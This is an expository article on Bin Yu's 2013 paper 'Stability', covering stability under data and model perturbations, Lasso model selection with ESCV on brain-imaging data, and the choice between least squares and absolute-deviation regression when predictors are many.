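# Bin Yu's "Stability" (2013) and stability as a principle of statistics

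## The 2013 paper and its definition of stability

In statistics, a conclusion is stable if it changes little when the data or the model changes in a stated, reasonable way. Statisticians had long checked for stability with particular tools in particular problems. In *Stability* (2013), Bin Yu argued that they should treat it as a general principle for building methods and judging results. Yu is a professor of statistics, electrical engineering and computational biology at the University of California, Berkeley. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' profile, *Bin Yu*, lists her field as the theory and practice of machine learning, with applications in neuroscience, genomics and medicine.

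The paper began as the Tukey Lecture, which Yu gave in Istanbul on July 9, 2012, at the World Congress of the Bernoulli Society, an international society for probability and mathematical statistics. The society picks a Tukey Lecturer every four years, and the Institute of Mathematical Statistics ranked the lectureship among the society's highest honours when it announced Yu's selection. After the lecture, the journal *Bernoulli* invited the paper for an issue marking 300 years since Jakob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi* (1713), a founding work of probability theory. Yu opens and closes the paper with passages from a 1962 essay by John Tukey, for whom the lecture is named, that urged statisticians to find out "how things really are".

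### Irreproducible science and the count of retractions

Yu starts from the premise that a finding becomes knowledge only when the same group, or preferably another, can reproduce it with new data. Researchers now often go on what she calls "fishing expeditions", running code over masses of data in search of facts rather than starting from a hypothesis, as an earlier generation would have. As evidence of a problem, she quotes an editorial in which the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang attributed 545 of 788 retractions (69%) to error and 197 (25%) to fraud, with 46 unexplained. Yu adds that statistical analyses "are likely to be involved in these errors".

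The figure doesn't support that "likely". Steen made the count in *Retractions in the scientific literature* (2011) by sorting the reasons given in retraction notices into fraud or error. Fraud meant fabricated or falsified data, and error meant more or less everything else. Retraction Watch's *Is scientific fraud on the rise?* (2011) covers a companion paper by Steen on the same data, in which "error" includes plagiarism, self-plagiarism and duplicate publication. Only 234 of the 788 papers (30%) involved a scientific mistake, which can be a mislabelled cell line as easily as a bad regression.

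The retraction notices were also unreliable. For *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications* (2012), Fang, Steen and Casadevall checked the notices for all 2,047 biomedical papers then listed as retracted in PubMed against investigators' reports and news coverage. One notice listed "flaws in methodological execution and data analysis" as the reason for retracting results in which a Harvard investigation had found many instances of fabrication and falsification. They moved 118 cases in Steen's original count from error to fraud. Error accounted for 21.3% of all retractions, and misconduct, including plagiarism and duplicate publication, for 67.4%. Fang and Casadevall had written the editorial Yu quoted, and their paper with Steen reversed the result of his original count after her lecture but before her paper came out.

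Counts based only on retraction notices still differ. *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature* (2012) attributed only 20% of retractions with a stated reason to research misconduct and 42% to "questionable data or interpretations", though that second category included alleged fraud. More recent figures support Fang and colleagues. In *Retractions in Rheumatology*, Vettori and Iudici (2026) found misconduct in 77.5% of a comparison group of 15,308 retracted medical papers, and data errors without misconduct in 13.1%.

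*Barriers to retraction may impede correction of the literature* (Retraction Watch, 2014) summarises a later study in which Casadevall, Steen and Fang examined 423 retractions for error. Analytical errors accounted for 12.2% of these before 2000 and 23.1% afterwards. Multiplying 23.1% by the 21.3% above attributes roughly one retraction in twenty to analytical error, though this is only an order of magnitude because the periods don't match. The rise supports Yu's argument. But laboratory errors such as contamination were also among the most common causes, and leaving out a few observations will not expose a contaminated cell line when the contamination affects every observation.

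None of this refutes the case for stability. A finding can disappear when someone drops a tenth of the data, yet never be retracted. Daniele Fanelli, who studies misconduct, told Retraction Watch that retraction statistics probably reflect which fields and countries have started retracting more than they reflect errors in general. Yu's argument has to rest on its statistical reasoning, and it doesn't need the 69% figure.

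### Perturbing the data and perturbing the model

Most of Yu's examples concern linear regression. An analyst has $n$ observations, each with a response $y$ and $p$ predictors, and models the response as a weighted sum of the predictors plus an error:

$$y = \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p + \varepsilon.$$

The weights $\beta$ are the coefficients, and ordinary least squares (OLS) estimates them by minimising the sum of squared errors. Data are high-dimensional when $p$ is comparable to $n$ or larger.

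Coefficients can be unstable even with two predictors. Suppose a model predicts body weight from height measured in the morning and height measured in the evening. The data determine the sum of the two coefficients well, but hardly determine how that sum is split between them. Removing a few people from the sample may shift most of the sum from one coefficient to the other while barely changing the predictions. This is a problem for an analyst who wants to know which predictor matters, but not for one who wants only predictions.

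To test stability, an analyst applies a perturbation, a deliberate change to the data or the model, and checks whether the conclusion changes. The jackknife leaves out one observation at a time and recomputes the estimate; Maurice Quenouille used it from 1949 to estimate bias, and Tukey in 1958 to estimate variance. Subsampling recomputes the estimate on many smaller samples from the same data, an idea that Yu traces to P. C. Mahalanobis in 1946. In the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron published in 1979, the analyst draws new data sets with replacement from the observed one, so some observations appear more than once and others not at all. Cross-validation, which goes back to papers by David Allen and Mervyn Stone in 1974, fits a model on part of the data and measures its prediction error on the part left out, repeating this for each part.

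Statisticians devised these tools for separate jobs: estimating bias, variance or prediction error. Yu treats them as versions of one operation.

Robust statistics covers perturbations of the model. Peter Huber wrote in 1981 that its concern is that the true distribution "deviates slightly from the assumed model", for example because the errors have heavier tails (more extreme values) than the normal distribution. Frank Hampel and colleagues wrote in 1986 that one could view robustness theories as "stability theories of statistical inference". Yu quotes this line twice, and it lets her use the word "stability" for both resampling and robustness.

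### Stability relative to an aim and a perturbation

Yu defines an analysis as statistically stable when its conclusions are "robust or stable to appropriate perturbations to data". She adds that stability is well defined only "relative to a particular aim and a particular perturbation to data (or model)". The aim might be estimation, prediction or a limiting distribution.

An example shows why the qualification matters. The aim is to estimate a typical value from the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5 and 26, and the perturbation is deleting one of them. The mean is 8 and the median is 4. Deleting 26 lowers both to 3.5, a drop of 4.5 for the mean but only 0.5 for the median. Anyone who had used the mean to conclude that a typical value exceeds 6 would have to withdraw that conclusion. Across all five possible deletions, the mean ranges from 3.5 to 9.5 and the median from 3.5 to 4.5.

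A claim that the median is stable is incomplete unless it specifies the perturbation and the aim. Suppose the worry is instead a misreading in the middle of the data, and the 4 should have been 4.9. Correcting it moves the median by 0.9 and the mean by 0.18, so here the mean is more stable. Under the bootstrap, the median usually changes little but occasionally jumps. In about 6% of resampled data sets, 26 appears at least three times out of five, which makes the median 26. If the numbers are insurance claims and the insurer needs the total bill, five times the mean gives it exactly, and the median's stability is no help.

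To explain which perturbations are appropriate, Yu draws on the brain-imaging laboratory she worked with. A volunteer can lie in a scanner only for so long, and scanner time costs money. The experimenter uses judgment to decide whether a session lasts two hours or ten minutes more or less than that. A scientific conclusion shouldn't depend on that choice, so it should still hold if a small share of the data is removed.

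Yu thinks statisticians will readily agree on subsampling or the bootstrap when the observations are independent draws from one distribution, or at least exchangeable (their order carries no information). With dependent data, such as a daily temperature record, an analyst instead resamples whole blocks of consecutive days, because shuffling single days would destroy the link between one day and the next. Beyond such cases, the meaning of "reasonable" in her abstract is open to dispute, and her readers discussed it.

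Yu also stretches "perturbation" to include repeating the experiment. Refitting a model to nine tenths of the old data takes minutes, but it can reveal only the instability that those data contain. A new experiment, in another laboratory with other instruments, can reveal a bias that every old observation shares. Yu allows for this difference by writing that reproducibility shows itself in stability "at a minimum". Stability under resampling is therefore a necessary test, but a finding can pass it and still be false.

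### The argument from theory

Yu's most ambitious claim is that stability already underlies the theory statisticians rely on. Her main example is the central limit theorem. If $X_1, \dots, X_n$ are independent draws from one distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then the normalised sum $S_n = (X_1 + \dots + X_n)/\sqrt{n}$ approaches a normal distribution as $n$ grows, whatever distribution the draws came from.

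One proof, which goes back to Jarl Waldemar Lindeberg, works by swapping. Replace $X_1$ with a normal variable $G_1$ that has the same mean and variance, then $X_2$ with $G_2$, and carry on until every term is normal. To see the effect of a single swap, write $U$ for the rest of the sum, take any smooth function $f$, and expand:

$$f\left(U + \frac{X_i}{\sqrt{n}}\right) = f(U) + \frac{X_i}{\sqrt{n}} f'(U) + \frac{X_i^2}{2n} f''(U) + \text{a remainder of order } n^{-3/2}.$$

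The three terms before the remainder have the same average for $X_i$ as for $G_i$, because the means and variances match and $U$ is independent of both. So one swap changes the average of $f(S_n)$ by order $n^{-3/2}$ (given a finite third moment), and all $n$ swaps together change it by order $n^{-1/2}$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows. The sum at the end of the chain is exactly normal, so the original sum is close to normal.

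Yu follows a version of the proof from Terence Tao's lecture notes, which uses swapping to show that the limit is the same for every such distribution and then a differential equation to identify it. In either version, the theorem holds because a small change to any one term has little effect on the distribution of the sum.

Yu's other example is learning theory, the mathematics of algorithms that learn to predict from data. An algorithm generalises well if it does about as well on new cases as on its training examples. Yu cites work from 1979 to 2010 that links this to stability, but she doesn't give the argument. In a simple version, suppose that replacing any one training example with a fresh one changes the algorithm's loss on any case by at most $\delta$. The old and fresh examples come from the same distribution, so swapping their roles, as in the earlier swapping argument, leaves all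 averages unchanged. The average gap between loss on the training data and loss on new cases is therefore at most $\delta$.

The central limit theorem gives Yu's argument only limited support. The perturbation is a mathematical device, and the distribution of a sum over many draws is what remains stable. This doesn't establish whether a particular analysis of a particular data set will hold up when a few observations are removed. The theorem describes the mean, for example, but the mean of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 26 falls from 8 to 3.5 when 26 is removed. The stability also depends on finite variance, without which the theorem in this form fails.

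Learning theory comes closer to practice, since an analyst can replace a training example and refit. But $\delta$ limits only the gap between two losses, not their size. An algorithm that ignores the data and always predicts zero has $\delta = 0$ but may predict terribly. The guarantee also concerns prediction, whereas Yu wants to know which predictors drive a response. Perturbation is a powerful method of proof across probability and statistics, and she is right to point out the connection. But the claim that scientists should demand stable conclusions is a different one, and it needs support from the applied problems in the rest of her paper.

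### The price of caution, and Yu's four points

Requiring stability has a drawback, which Yu acknowledges. A subsample is smaller than the full sample, so an analyst who requires effects to appear in subsamples will miss some real ones, especially small ones. For example, a treatment effect that lies 2.5 standard errors from zero in the full data would lie only about 1.8 standard errors from zero, on average, in a random half, short of the conventional threshold of 1.96.

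Yu accepts the resulting conservatism and thinks it may even do good in a scientific environment "of over-claims". She doesn't quantify the tradeoff, which surely varies with the problem. A biologist choosing which of a thousand genes to study for the next three years loses a great deal by chasing a false lead. But in a drug trial looking for a rare side effect, the conservative statistical answer, "no effect detected", is not the cautious one for the patients.

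Yu concludes that attention to stability helps scientists arrive at models they can interpret and rely on, especially in high dimensions. Her evidence is the brain-imaging study, in which ESCV, a stability-based rule for choosing a model, discarded most of the predictors with little loss of accuracy. She also presents stability as a general principle on which to build statistical methods for different purposes. Its meaning in high dimensions still needs working out, she adds, because instability there can come from variation between samples, heavy-tailed errors or both. For this last point she relies on a result about when OLS outperforms least absolute deviation (LAD), a more robust method that minimises absolute errors.

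Yu also argues that referees of scientific and statistical papers, and the statistics curriculum, should put more emphasis on the stability of conclusions. She does not spell out what a referee should ask for. When authors report that a few predictors drive a response, a referee could, for example, ask them to refit the model on random subsamples and report how often the same predictors are selected. Yu does not say how often that must happen for the conclusion to count as stable.

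## Choosing a stable Lasso model for brain-imaging data

Yu's first applied problem came from the brain-imaging laboratory of the neuroscientist Jack Gallant at Berkeley. Three volunteers watched film clips during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), a slow and indirect measure of neural activity based on oxygen in the blood. The scans divide the brain into small cubes called voxels, which Yu describes as about a millimetre on each side, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. The aim was to find which visual features make each voxel respond.

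The researchers gave every voxel its own encoding model, a linear regression that predicts the voxel's signal from the film. The predictors are the outputs of Gabor filters, each of which measures how strongly a striped pattern of one orientation and stripe width appears at one place in the picture. The version for films also measures motion. Gabor filters have a basis in biology because they detect angled edges, and David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported in 1959 that simple cells in a cat's primary visual cortex do roughly the same. Because the blood response is slow, the regression includes each filter's output at four time lags.

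The team fitted the models on one batch of film, used a second to decide how many features to keep, and tested the result on a third by correlating predicted with measured signals. The models predicted well, but Yu saw the scientific task as "finding the features that might drive a voxel", and good prediction alone doesn't identify those features.

### What the reconstructed films show

The best-known use of these models ran them in reverse, from brain signals to images. In *Reconstructing visual experiences from brain activity evoked by natural movies* (2011), Nishimoto, Vu and colleagues used only a volunteer's brain signals to produce blurry films of what the volunteer had been watching. *Time* magazine named the work one of the 50 best inventions of the year.

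*Decoding fMRI activity evoked by natural movies* (2011), a post on the blog xcorr, explains the procedure. The team collected a library of YouTube clips, about 5,000 hours according to the science-film site Labocine (2011). The encoding models predict the signals each clip would evoke. The decoder ranks the clips by how well those predictions match the measured signals, then averages the top 100.

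The pictures therefore come from the library, and the encoding models contribute only their predictions. Two sets of models could rely on different features but predict the same signals, and so produce the same film. The same problem arose with morning and evening height, but here there are thousands of predictors instead of two.

Good prediction does support a weaker conclusion. According to Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025), in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, if a model predicts activity in some part of the brain, one can conclude that this part encodes some of the information in the features. Even this conclusion needs care. In an example from the Gallant Lab's online tutorial, *Fit a voxelwise encoding model with motion-energy features*, faces in films always appear in the same part of the screen. Filters for that part of the screen could then predict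 the activity of a voxel that responds to faces, although the filters carry no information about faces as such.

### Why the Lasso selects different features on different subsamples

To get a model small enough to inspect, the team used the Lasso. As Yu defines it, the Lasso chooses the coefficients $\beta_1, \dots, \beta_p$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(y_i - \sum_{j=1}^{p} x_{ij}\,\beta_j\Bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{p}|\beta_j|.$$

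Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th of the $n$ measured signals, $x_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ for that signal, and $X$ is the $n \times p$ table of these values. The first term penalises poor fit and the second penalises large coefficients. A larger $\lambda$ sets more coefficients to exactly zero, so varying $\lambda$ gives a path of models, from one with many features to one with none. Cross-validation (CV) is the usual way to choose $\lambda$.

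In 2013 Yu reported that such sparse linear models predicted fMRI responses to images about as well as neural networks and kernel machines (another flexible, nonlinear method), and were easier to interpret. That comparison is now old, and sparsity is less central to this work than it was then. *Movie reconstruction from mouse visual cortex activity* (Bauer, Margrie and Clopath, 2026) reconstructed ten-second films shown to mice by working backwards through a neural-network model of recorded neurons. For human fMRI, Dupré la Tour and colleagues still fit one linear model per voxel, but with ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients and leaves practically all of them nonzero. The Gallant Lab tutorial refits the 2011 model in the same way.

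The Lasso can be unstable when predictors are correlated. Suppose two features, scaled to unit length, have a correlation of 0.9, their inner products with the signal are 10 and 9.4, and $\lambda = 10$. The Lasso gives the first feature a coefficient of 5. The second feature's inner product with the residual is then $9.4 - 0.9 \times 5 = 4.9$, just below the entry threshold $\lambda/2 = 5$, so its coefficient is zero. On another subsample the inner products might be 9.4 and 10, and the Lasso would select the second feature and drop the first. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 would keep both features, with coefficients of 3.6 and 3.1 on the first subsample and 3.1 and 3.6 on the second.

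Cross-validation can't determine which feature belongs in the model, because the two versions predict almost equally well. It also tends to select too many features, since an unnecessary feature with a small coefficient does little harm to prediction. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, demonstrated this with 115 bacterial samples and 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, which destroyed any real link between the shuffled genes and the response. The model chosen by cross-validation included 14 of the shuffled genes.

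Two earlier methods address this by running the Lasso many times and comparing the selected sets. *Bolasso* (Bach, 2008) fits the Lasso to many bootstrap samples (128 in the simulations) and keeps only the features selected every time. With a suitable penalty, each fit includes all the relevant features with probability approaching 1 but includes each irrelevant feature only some of the time, so taking the intersection removes the irrelevant ones. The original proof covers a fixed number of predictors. *Model-Consistent Sparse Estimation through the Bootstrap* (Bach, 2009) adds a two-step version for high-dimensional data.

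Stability selection, the method of Meinshausen and Bühlmann, is less strict. The analyst draws random half-samples and keeps every feature whose selection frequency reaches a cutoff $\pi$. If an average half-sample yields $q$ selected features over the range of penalties tried, the expected number of false selections is at most

$$\frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}.$$

With 50 features selected out of 4,088 and a cutoff of 90%, the bound is 0.76. But the guarantee assumes that the selections of irrelevant features are exchangeable, so that none is more likely to be selected than another. An irrelevant feature closely correlated with a relevant one breaks this assumption, and correlated data contain many such features. Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that the assumption is "perhaps stronger than one would wish".

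### How ESCV chooses the penalty

In *Estimation Stability with Cross Validation (ESCV)*, Lim and Yu (2015) kept the ordinary Lasso path and looked for a better way to choose a model from it. Yu had already used the method in her 2013 paper. ESCV reuses the fits from cross-validation, typically ten, whereas the two methods above need many more.

At each penalty on a grid, cross-validation produces $V$ Lasso fits, one for each part of the data left out. Each fit $k$ then yields fitted values for all $n$ observations, $\hat Y[k;\lambda] = X\hat\beta[k;\lambda]$. With $\bar Y[\lambda]$ for their average over the $V$ fits, estimation stability is

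$$ES(\lambda) = \frac{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{k=1}^{V}\left\|\hat Y[k;\lambda] - \bar Y[\lambda]\right\|_2^2}{\left\|\bar Y[\lambda]\right\|_2^2}.$$

The numerator is the variance of the fitted values across subsamples, and the denominator is the squared size of their mean. A low value means a stable fit.

An example with two folds and two observations shows why the division matters. Suppose three penalties, from light to heavy, give these fitted values:

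| Penalty | First fit | Second fit | Mean | Variance | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (2, 2) | 2 | 0.25 |
| Medium | (2.2, 1.8) | (1.8, 2.2) | (2, 2) | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Heavy | (0.2, 0) | (0, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.02 | 1 |

The variance is lowest under the heavy penalty only because that penalty has shrunk both fits almost to zero. Relative to their size, the fits disagree completely. Dividing the variance by the squared size of the mean fit changes the choice to the medium penalty, where the fits are both substantial and similar. Lim and Yu compare ES to the reciprocal of a test statistic, so a low value corresponds to an effect that is large relative to its standard error.

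They look for a local minimum of ES, a penalty at which the fits agree better than at neighbouring penalties. The idea is that fits from different subsamples converge as the penalty approaches the right level, then diverge as each begins to fit the noise in its own subsample.

Stability alone can't be the criterion, since an estimate that equals 5 whatever the data has an ES of zero and is worthless. The Lasso doesn't produce such an estimate, but ES can still be misleading because its curve usually has a local minimum even when the response is unrelated to the predictors. Lim and Yu therefore take the lowest local minimum among penalties at least as large as the one cross-validation selects. If there is none, they take the smallest ES in that range. When the data are mostly noise, cross-validation will probably select the empty model, and ESCV must then do the same. When there is a real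 signal, cross-validation tends to include too many features, so it makes sense to search larger penalties.

This rule sets only an upper limit on the model's size. It does not require the chosen model to predict nearly as well as the cross-validated one, so an analyst has to check that afterwards.

A larger difficulty is that ES measures the stability of fitted values, while the scientist cares about which features are selected. In the earlier example, one subsample gave the first feature a coefficient of 5 and the other gave the second feature the same coefficient. The two fits have no feature in common, yet their ES is only 0.05, because features with a correlation of 0.9 produce similar fitted values. Lim and Yu admit that using fitted values seems counterintuitive, but they found that differences between coefficients varied too wildly to be useful when predictors were strongly dependent.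 They also point out that ESCV and CV choose from the same path, so any failure of the Lasso itself affects both. ESCV can remove features that a heavier penalty would remove, but it can't determine which of two highly correlated features the brain responds to.

### Results on brain data

For the film data, Yu used $n = 7{,}200$ observations, a reduced set of $p = 8{,}556$ features and 2,088 voxels with strong signals. ESCV kept 24.3 features per voxel on average, compared with 58.8 for CV. The average correlation between predicted and measured signals was 0.499 for ESCV and 0.506 for CV.

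The nearly unchanged correlation is more informative than the 60% reduction in model size, because ESCV models can't be larger than CV models by construction, so some reduction was expected. The correlation shows that the extra features added little to prediction. They may still affect the voxel, since dropping one of two correlated features reduces accuracy only slightly even if both matter.

The locations of the selected features provide better evidence. A voxel in the early visual cortex should respond to one small region of the visual field. Yu plotted the selected features for three voxels from one volunteer, and ESCV's selections were fewer and more concentrated than CV's. Lim and Yu found the same pattern in a different experiment from the Gallant Lab, in which a volunteer saw 1,500 still images. In four randomly chosen voxels, ESCV selected features that clustered in one area, while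 the extra features that CV selected were scattered across the image. The fitting procedure had no information about location, so it did not force the features to cluster.

That is real support from outside the statistics, but it comes from only seven voxels. A measure of clustering over all 2,088 would have been more convincing. It is also unclear how much ES contributed, because any heavier penalty might discard scattered features first. On the still images, running cross-validation with two folds instead of ten cut the average model for the 100 best-predicted voxels from 70.2 features to 41.0, compared with 30.1 for ESCV. Lim and Yu compared only the sizes of these models. Neither paper reports how often the features chosen by ESCV reappear when the whole procedure is repeated on fresh subsamples, which is the most direct test of a stable selection.

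Lim and Yu also checked ESCV against an earlier cell-biology study, which had used additional experiments to identify which of 22 signalling pathways control the release of seven cytokines (proteins that immune cells use to communicate). With about 100 samples per cytokine, ESCV recovered all but one of the pathways in that study's final model. CV selected many more pathways than ESCV.

### Simulations with a known answer

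Lim and Yu also counted mistakes on simulated data, where the true predictors are known. They generated data sets with $n = 100$ and $p = 300$, in which ten predictors had nonzero coefficients and every pair of predictors had the same correlation, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. They scored the selections by the F-measure, which combines the share of selected predictors that are true with the share of true predictors that are selected. A perfect score is 1. The third method they compared was the extended Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a formula that penalizes a model for each predictor it uses.

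| Correlation | Noise (standard deviation) | ESCV | CV | Extended BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.579 | 0.351 | 0.726 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.356 | 0.332 | 0.065 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.444 | 0.429 | 0.469 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.338 | 0.302 | 0.330 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.368 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.186 | 0.179 | 0.173 |

When predictors are uncorrelated and noise is low, ESCV and CV both find nearly all ten real predictors, but ESCV adds an average of 14.5 false ones, compared with 37 for CV. This advantage disappears at a correlation of 0.9, where both methods select about 33 predictors, of which 25 are false. This is a problem for ESCV, because correlated predictors were the reason for wanting a new rule.

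But a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of predictors is extreme. Gabor filters probably correlate mainly with their neighbours, which is closer to another of Lim and Yu's designs, where the 300 predictors are split into ten blocks and correlate only within their block. At a within-block correlation of 0.5 and low noise, ESCV reduced the false selections from 31.7 to 20.7 and lost almost no real predictors. At 0.9 the reduction was smaller, from 28.6 to 25.2. ESCV therefore helps when correlation is moderate or local, but helps less as correlation grows stronger.

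Extended BIC selects predictors better than ESCV at low noise, by a wide margin when the predictors are uncorrelated. But at high noise and zero correlation, extended BIC keeps too few, averaging fewer than two. Brain signals are noisy, which is a fair reason to prefer ESCV for them, but ESCV isn't the best selector in general. Its selections also need cautious interpretation, because more than half of the predictors it kept were false even in the favorable case of zero correlation and low noise.

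### A theorem against sparse and stable algorithms

Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Uniform stability is a version of the bound $\delta$ from learning theory. It concerns deleting an observation instead of replacing it, and it must hold for every possible data set. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for ridge regression, but Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved in *Robust Regression and Lasso* that it doesn't shrink at all for the Lasso.

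The proof constructs a data set in which every feature appears twice, in identical columns, except in one added observation. In that observation, the response and the first copy of each feature are zero, but the second copy is not. If the Lasso is fitted with this observation included, it can put all its weight on the first copies, which predict the added response perfectly. Without the observation, the two copies are interchangeable, so a solution that puts all the weight on the second copies is equally good. That solution can predict the added response badly, however many other observations there are. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2012) extended the result from the Lasso to sparse algorithms in general in *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable*.

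ESCV can still be useful despite this result because it relies on a weaker form of stability. Uniform stability must hold for the worst possible data set and new case, and the proof requires an exact tie between features, which is rare in real measurements. ES measures how much the fitted values vary across a few subsamples of the actual data, and that variation can be small on many data sets.

But the theorem does mean that no rule for choosing $\lambda$ can guarantee that the Lasso is stable in general, unless it selects no features. ES can also fail to detect the instability that the proof relies on. The two solutions give identical fitted values on every ordinary observation, so when $n$ is large, switching between them barely changes ES. The same thing could happen in a brain-imaging study if two features always appeared together in the training films. A neuroscientist would discover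 that the Lasso had selected the wrong feature only when a new film showed one without the other.

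## Heavy-tailed errors and the bootstrap when predictors are many

The encoding models for the brain data minimise squared errors, so a few extreme measurements can strongly influence the fit. Statisticians who expect heavy-tailed errors often minimise absolute errors (LAD) instead. Yu asked whether LAD would have made the brain models more stable. She had reason to doubt it, because in high dimensions removing some observations can severely change a fitted model even when the errors are normal. She wanted to know how this variation between samples interacts with heavy tails.

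### The classical answer for few predictors

Yu's test case is the double-exponential distribution, with density $f(x) = \tfrac12 e^{-|x|}$ and variance 2. It has a sharp peak at zero, and about 1.4% of its values lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.27% for a normal distribution.

Write $\rho$ for the loss on one observation and $\psi$ for its derivative. When $p$ is fixed and $n$ grows, the variance of each estimated coefficient is proportional to

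$$\frac{E[\psi(\varepsilon)^2]}{\left(E[\psi'(\varepsilon)]\right)^2},$$

a classical formula that appears in Bickel (2012), *Robustness and High Dimensional Data*, the slides of a talk by one of Yu's coauthors. For OLS, $\rho(x) = x^2/2$ and $\psi(x) = x$, so the ratio is the error variance, 2. For LAD, $\psi$ is the sign of the error and the numerator is 1. Because the sign jumps by 2 at zero, the denominator is $(2f(0))^2$, which is also 1. LAD therefore has half the variance of OLS, and an analyst using OLS would need twice as many observations for the same precision.

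In general, with few predictors, the best loss is $-\log f$, which gives the maximum likelihood estimate. For double-exponential errors, this loss is $|x|$ plus a constant.

### The result for many predictors

Yu worked on the high-dimensional case with Noureddine El Karoui, Derek Bean, Peter Bickel and Chinghway Lim. In their 2013 result, $p/n$ tends to a constant $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 as $n$ grows. Each observation's predictors are an independent draw from a multivariate normal distribution. The errors are independent of the predictors and of each other, with mean zero and finite variance $\sigma^2$, and the fit has no penalty.

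Under these assumptions one can rescale the predictors to be uncorrelated with variance 1. Let $r$ be the length of the error vector $\hat\beta - \beta$. As $n$ and $p$ grow, $r$ settles at a constant that depends on the loss, the error distribution and $\kappa$. The error vector is equally likely to point in any direction, so each coefficient has variance $r^2/p$, and the loss with the smaller $r$ is better. Two equations determine the limit:

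$$E\left[\mathrm{prox}_c'(\hat z)\right] = 1 - \kappa, \qquad E\left[\left(\hat z - \mathrm{prox}_c(\hat z)\right)^2\right] = \kappa r^2,$$

where

$$\hat z = \varepsilon + rZ, \qquad \mathrm{prox}_c(x) = \arg\min_y \left[\rho(y) + \frac{(x-y)^2}{2c}\right].$$

Here $Z$ is a standard normal variable independent of $\varepsilon$. The sum $\hat z$ is the effective error, meaning the model's prediction error on an observation left out of the fit. It combines that observation's own error with noise from estimating the coefficients. The function $\mathrm{prox}_c$ maps $\hat z$ to the smaller residual that remains once the fit includes the observation. The positive constant $c$, which the equations determine together with $r$, measures how strongly one observation pulls the fit towards itself. The first equation fixes the average rate at which residuals change with effective errors, and the second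 makes the estimation noise consistent with the combined pull of all the observations.

OLS has an exact solution. Minimising $y^2/2 + (x-y)^2/(2c)$ gives $\mathrm{prox}_c(x) = x/(1+c)$, so the first equation becomes $1/(1+c) = 1-\kappa$. The difference $\hat z - \mathrm{prox}_c(\hat z)$ is then $\kappa\hat z$. Since $\hat z$ has variance $\sigma^2 + r^2$, the second equation becomes $\kappa^2(\sigma^2 + r^2) = \kappa r^2$, and

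$$r^2 = \frac{\kappa\sigma^2}{1-\kappa}.$$

With double-exponential errors ($\sigma^2 = 2$) and half as many predictors as observations, $r^2 = 2$.

For LAD, $\mathrm{prox}_c$ sets values within $c$ of zero to zero and moves all others towards zero by $c$. The first equation then requires a share $\kappa$ of the residuals to be zero, as expected, since a LAD fit with $p$ predictors passes through $p$ of the observations. The second equation has to be solved numerically. At $\kappa = 0.1$, $r^2$ is about 0.17 for LAD and 0.22 for OLS, so LAD is still more accurate. At $\kappa = 0.5$, it is about 2.3 for LAD and 2 for OLS. Yu reports that the order reverses at a $\kappa$ of about 0.3. In a comparison that Bickel shows, with $n = 1{,}000$ and 1,000 simulation runs, the $r^2$ predicted by the equations for LAD was within 2.5% of the simulated average.

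### Why the advantage of LAD disappears

Yu's explanation is that the loss has to suit $\hat z$, which looks less like a double-exponential variable as $\kappa$ grows. Under OLS, the normal part $rZ$ accounts for exactly a fraction $\kappa$ of the variance of $\hat z$. That is most of the variance when $\kappa$ is close to 1, but only about 30% at the crossover. Even 30% can be enough because LAD depends on the sharp peak of the error density at zero, and a little normal noise rounds it off. At $\kappa = 0.1$, the density of LAD's effective error at zero has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.37.

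If neither loss suits $\hat z$ exactly, a third might do better. Bean (2013), in *High-dimensional regression*, presents the optimal loss, which Bean, Bickel, El Karoui and Yu derived for errors whose log density is concave:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{opt}}(x) = \left(P_2 + r_{\mathrm{opt}}^2 \log f_{r_{\mathrm{opt}}}\right)^*(x) - P_2(x), \qquad P_2(x) = \frac{x^2}{2}.$$

Here $f_r$ is the density of $\varepsilon + rZ$, and the star denotes the convex conjugate, $g^*(x) = \max_y[xy - g(y)]$. The number $r_{\mathrm{opt}}$ is the smallest limiting error any convex loss can reach. It solves $r^2 I(r) = \kappa$, where $I(r)$ is the Fisher information of $f_r$, a measure of how precisely the centre of that density can be estimated from data. For normal errors, $I(r) = 1/(\sigma^2 + r^2)$, which gives the OLS formula, so OLS is optimal at every $\kappa$.

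For double-exponential errors, the optimal loss is rounded near zero, like squared error, and almost straight further out, like absolute error. At $\kappa = 0.5$, Bean gives $r_{\mathrm{opt}} \approx 1.35$, so $r^2$ is about 1.82, which is 9% below OLS. This gain is modest, and the method requires the analyst to know the error distribution, whereas robust statistics exists largely because analysts don't know it. The natural next problem is to find a loss that works well for all error distributions close to normal, which Bickel listed as open in 2012.

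### What the leave-one-out proof shows about stability

The proof removes one observation or one predictor at a time. The estimate fitted without observation $i$ is independent of that observation's predictors, so the model's error on it is $\varepsilon_i$ plus a normal term with standard deviation close to $r$. This is where $\hat z$ comes from. Putting the observation back pulls the fit towards it and shrinks that error to the residual.

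To find the distribution of a predictor's coefficient, Bickel wrote the coefficient in terms of the residuals from a fit without that predictor. Those residuals are independent of the removed predictor, so the coefficient is approximately a weighted sum of independent normal values. He called the results "semi-heuristic" but added that a proof was by then available.

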